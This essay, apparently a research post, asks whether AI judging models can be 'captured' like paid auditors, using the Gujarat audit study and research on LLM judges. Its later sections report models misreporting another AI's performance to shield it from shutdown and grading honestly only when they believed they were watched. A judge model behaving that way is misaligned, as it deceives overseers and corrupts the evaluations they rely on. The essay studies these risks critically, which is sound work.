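Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much of the improvement came from ending the payments and how much from the checks or the accuracy bonus. They use "regulatory capture" more narrowly, for the possibility that officials had deliberately set a limit that the plants could just meet, and they reject that explanation because so many plants were over the limit. But the auditors fit the broader meaning of capture. They favoured the plants they were checking because those plants chose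 and paid them.

### Four tests for a reviewing model

The Gujarat results suggest four tests for capture. Each has a counterpart for a reviewing model.

- The errors favour one party. The auditors' errors mostly made plants look cleaner than they were. A captured model would approve bad work much more often than it rejected good work.
- The errors follow the relationship. The same audit firm was more generous to plants that paid it. A captured model would score the same answer higher if it came from a sibling model, a client or a past collaborator.
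- The checker knows better than it reports. An auditor who never took a sample knows that the reported figure is not a measurement. A captured model would find a serious fault and then leave it out, or approve the work regardless.
- The errors fade when someone cuts the tie. False passes fell sharply in Gujarat's new system. A captured model would become fairer once it no longer knew whose work it was reading, or an unrelated model that took over the job would be fairer.

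Credit rating agencies, which assess how likely borrowers are to repay, provide human examples of two of these signs. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Another study found that an agency's internal monitoring team judged certain complex debts more accurately than the team that issued the ratings, so the agency had better information than its ratings conveyed. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

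Other faults can produce one of these signs but not the whole set.

| Explanation | Favours one party | Follows the relationship | Knows better | Fades when the tie is cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | Sometimes | No | No | No |
| Haste | If approving is quicker | No | No | No |
| Honest leniency | Yes | No | No | No |
| Paid capture | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Cultural capture | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Perhaps slowly |

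A culturally captured regulator believes its own verdict, so finding no hidden knowledge does not rule out capture. The belief may also outlast the relationship that produced it. In a model, a preference that comes from the prompt should disappear in a new session, but one that comes from training will stay until the model is retrained or replaced.

Incompetence is a strong alternative to capture as an explanation for many of reviewing models' errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that a judge gave 4 out of 5 to code that a person had given 2, apparently because it gave more weight to tidy names and comments than to what the code would do. In another case, a judge failed an AI agent for not mentioning a stray fragment of punctuation, an omission that a captured judge would have let pass.

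A consistent lean toward approval does not prove capture either. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Every judge's most common error was accepting an unfinished task, which made up two-thirds of all mistakes. This error occurred in every model family, so a tie between particular judges and agents is an unlikely cause. The judges may be worse at noticing missing steps than at recognising the steps that are present.

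Haste explains less of judges' leniency than one might expect, at least on easy material. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found that lower reasoning effort made judges neither more lenient nor less accurate, while the choice of model made the largest difference. The judges were already right 96.5% of the time about whether answers were accurate, so extra effort could improve little. Haste and capture can also occur together, as in Gujarat, where auditors who had agreed on a favourable result had no reason to pay for a laboratory.

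### The argument that models are captured

The argument has four premises:

1. A checker can be captured without receiving payment or meaning to favour anyone.
2. Reviewing models favour some of the parties whose work they check.
3. They have relationships with those parties.
4. The relationships cause the favour.

Kwak's account supports the first premise, though Carpenter and Moss would reject it unless the industry had set out to exert this influence. Kwak accepts that cultural capture does not always meet their definition.

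The second premise is true of some models on some tasks. Generous scores alone are not enough to support it, since most of the 2026 models in Guo's test were harsher than human reviewers. But a harsh model can still favour one party. For example, it could fail 90% of other models' bad answers but only 60% of its own bad answers.

The third premise holds only for some pairings of reviewer and work, such as a model judging text from its own family or talking to the author whose work it reviews. When a model reviews a conference paper that a stranger wrote without a model, it has no obvious tie to anyone, so any excessive praise needs a different explanation.

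An objection to the whole argument is that a model has no interests of its own to serve. In the traditional theory, regulators favor the industry they oversee because they want something, such as a bribe, a larger budget or a well-paid job in that industry. A model has no career, cannot spend money, and faces no consequences if a paper's author is disappointed.

But cultural capture works without a bargain of this kind. The regulator who said "I'm one of you", for example, was not taking a bribe. All three of Kwak's mechanisms have rough counterparts in models. Some models favour text from their own model family, papers with famous names on them, or people who push back in conversation.

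The reply is weaker than it looks because Kwak's mechanisms depend on human psychology. He draws on research suggesting that people get satisfaction from behaving like members of their group. A model may prefer its own answer without anything like a sense of belonging, either because the wording is easy for it to predict or because it is repeating the mistake that produced the answer.

Still, favouritism can harm someone who relies on a verdict, whatever is going on inside the checker. If a shopkeeper sets a scale to read heavy, customers will overpay even though the scale has no motives. But a scale that reads heavy for every buyer and seller because of a manufacturing fault is merely inaccurate. The difference is why the scale reads heavy and whom that helps, so the argument about models depends mostly on its fourth premise.

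### Whether the relationship causes the favour

Evidence of self-preference in reviewing models varies with the model and the task. In one comparison, judges from the same family as the model that wrote a text supported it more than unrelated judges did. In another, most of the apparent bias disappeared when a judge's own mistakes were compared with other models' mistakes.

*JANUS* (2026), a test of how models slant factual writing, includes a small experiment on removing a judge's tie to the model it rates. Its main judge, Qwen3-8B, had rated the slant in sentences by Qwen and Llama models. The researchers repeated the test with a larger Llama model as the judge. Because two judges may use a scale differently, they compared how much the estimated framing effect, their measure of slant, changed for each model's text. It rose from 0.185 to 0.294 for Qwen's sentences and from 0.234 to 0.315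 for Llama's.

If the Qwen judge had been lenient towards its own family, replacing it should have raised the estimate for Qwen's text more than the estimate for Llama's. The two increases differed by only 0.029, with a 95% interval from −0.039 to 0.096. This double subtraction, the same as in Gujarat, gives no evidence of favouritism, although the interval is compatible with a modest amount. The new judge was a Llama model, so any favouritism it showed towards Llama's text would also have added to the difference.

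Capture is a poor general explanation of leniency, because Claude Opus became much harsher while its relationship to the authors stayed the same. Deference in a simulated audit firm does not fit capture well either, since the models gave way more to their own firm's partner than to the client's finance chief. The Gujarat auditors, by contrast, had served the client.

Some models seem to find more problems than their scores reflect. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted most papers in Guo's sample but far fewer when it reread its own criticisms in a new session. This resembles the rating agency whose monitoring team was more accurate than its ratings team. But a fault in how the model turns criticisms into a score would produce the same gap, and there is no evidence linking the gap to any particular author. To establish capture, researchers would need to show that the gap widens for authors with whom the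 model has a relationship.

### Judges that know what a low score will do

A more direct approach is to give the judge a reason to spare the model under review. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three open models judge whether 1,520 fixed responses were safe. Each model judged every response once without a note and once with each of three notes. One note said that low scores would lead to the judged model's retraining, another that they would lead to its permanent shutdown, and the third that high scores would lead to its release to millions of people.

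Gupta and colleagues report that the notes reduced the share of responses judged unsafe by an average of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge and the note. Their detailed results for the two safety benchmarks give smaller averages, from about 0.3 to 2.6 points. The effect was largest on borderline responses. In the most extreme case they highlight, the share of these responses that a judge called unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%.

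That case came from the promise of release, which puzzled Gupta and colleagues because they had expected the prospect of millions of users to make judges stricter. But release also rewards the judged model, so a judge that favoured the model would be lenient under all three notes.

Other details fit favouritism less well. The threat of shutdown had no larger effect than the threat of retraining, although shutdown is the worse outcome for the judged model. On everyday questions from MT-Bench, the notes made the judges harsher toward responses that refused to help, which would hurt the judged model rather than protect it.

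The experiment also had no neutral note, such as one about archiving the scores, so it is unclear whether the consequences shifted the verdicts or whether any extra paragraph about the evaluation would have done the same.

Chance is also a concern with effects this small. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), rerunning an unchanged GPT-4.1 judge changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts, although the total score moved by only about one point. Gupta and colleagues compared the runs with each of the three notes to the same single run without a note. If that run happened to be slightly strict, all three notes would appear to make the judge lenient. They count 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, including those in which nothing changed.

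One of the judges writes out its reasoning, and a keyword search of 4,560 judgments found no mention of the consequences. Gupta and colleagues call the shift "evaluation faking", which suggests that the judge knowingly misreports its assessment. The lack of any mention is equally consistent with the note having influenced the judge as any change of wording can. All three judges were open models, so the results may not apply to leading commercial ones.

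The strongest evidence that a judge's errors can depend on its relationship with the system it is grading comes from tests in which the two had a shared past. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models sometimes acted without being asked to protect another AI system from shutdown, including by misreporting its performance. They did so more when the records described the other system as cooperative. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that in some cases the models graded accurately only when they thought people were watching.

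*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, found an effect in the same direction as the original study in most of the scenarios it repeated, but the size sometimes differed a good deal. It also replaced the AI system with a human employee who would be fired for a low grade. The models protected the human about as much, so loyalty to other AI systems is not a good explanation.

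In these results, the models showed more favour when the relationship was stronger, and at times they appeared to conceal something. But they also protected systems that the records described as uncooperative, so they may have been partly reluctant to cause harm. A human examiner might hesitate to fail a stranger who would lose a job over it, and we would call that misplaced mercy, not capture. It is harder to explain the extra protection for good collaborators as reluctance to cause harm.

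The researchers also designed the tasks so that an honest grade would do harm and the judge had information about that harm. A model reviewing a conference paper normally has no history with the author and no information about the consequences of a rejection. Organisations that use models to decide whether other models stay in service are closer to the tested situation, but they can easily leave the consequences and the shared history out of the judge's prompt.

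### What the developers stand to gain

The company that sells a model has interests, even if the model has none. GitHub and Anthropic both offer tools that write code and tools that review it. A lenient reviewing tool would make the writing tool look better and give programmers less to fix. But customers may stop paying for reviews that never find anything, so a company also has a reason to make its reviewer report more faults, including false ones.

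Customers' interests also differ from those of the Gujarat plants. A plant bought an audit to satisfy the regulator, whereas a software company usually wants to find its bugs before its users do. The Gujarat problem is more likely to return when the buyer needs a verdict to convince somebody else, as when an AI company chooses the judge for a public comparison of its own model with rivals.

Such a company could get a flattering result from a judge that has no bias toward it. Versions of one model can differ greatly in leniency, as those of Claude Opus do, so someone who needed approvals could try several and publish the verdicts of the most lenient. Kwak describes something similar among bank regulators, where the US Office of Thrift Supervision seems to have attracted fee-paying banks by promising lax regulation. Testing one judge at a time would not reveal this kind of capture, because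 the relationship affects which judge is chosen, not how that judge behaves.

A remedy based on the Gujarat reforms could have an outside body choose the judge before anyone sees the results, and have people recheck a random sample of the judge's verdicts.

Developers also benefit when conferences adopt their products. OpenAI donated the credits that paid for the model-written reviews at AAAI's 2026 conference, which gave its model publicity and a very large trial. There is no published evidence that the donation changed a review or a decision. People made the decisions, which limited any influence but did not rule it out. To look for an effect, the organisers could have another company's model review the same papers. They could then check whether GPT-5, relative to the other model, was kinder to papers that reported good results for OpenAI's models than to other papers.

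ICLR's *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (2026) announced that each author submitting to ICLR 2027 could get free feedback on one paper from a system built on Google's Gemini models. Only the authors could see the feedback, and the conference did not use the tool in reviewing. Google promised to delete the papers within a week of the programme's end and not to train its models on them.

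ICLR cites surveys from earlier conferences that used the tool. In a pilot at STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, 94% of participants found the feedback helpful. At ICML, 31% of responding authors with experimental results said it had prompted them to run new experiments. These figures measure how useful authors found the tool, and ICLR reports no effect on reviewers' verdicts.

Gemini may affect reviews indirectly, because a paper revised on its advice may appeal more to a reviewer who consults Gemini. The paper may have improved, or it may now fit that model's preferences, though nobody has shown that the latter happens. Comparing papers whose authors used the tool with other papers would not show which explanation is right, since careful authors may be more likely to ask for feedback. If more authors wanted feedback than Google could serve, ICLR could allocate it by lottery,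 then have people and models from several companies rate the papers that received feedback and those that did not. A gain mainly in Gemini's ratings would suggest that the feedback had only fitted papers to Gemini's preferences, since better papers should score higher with every rater.
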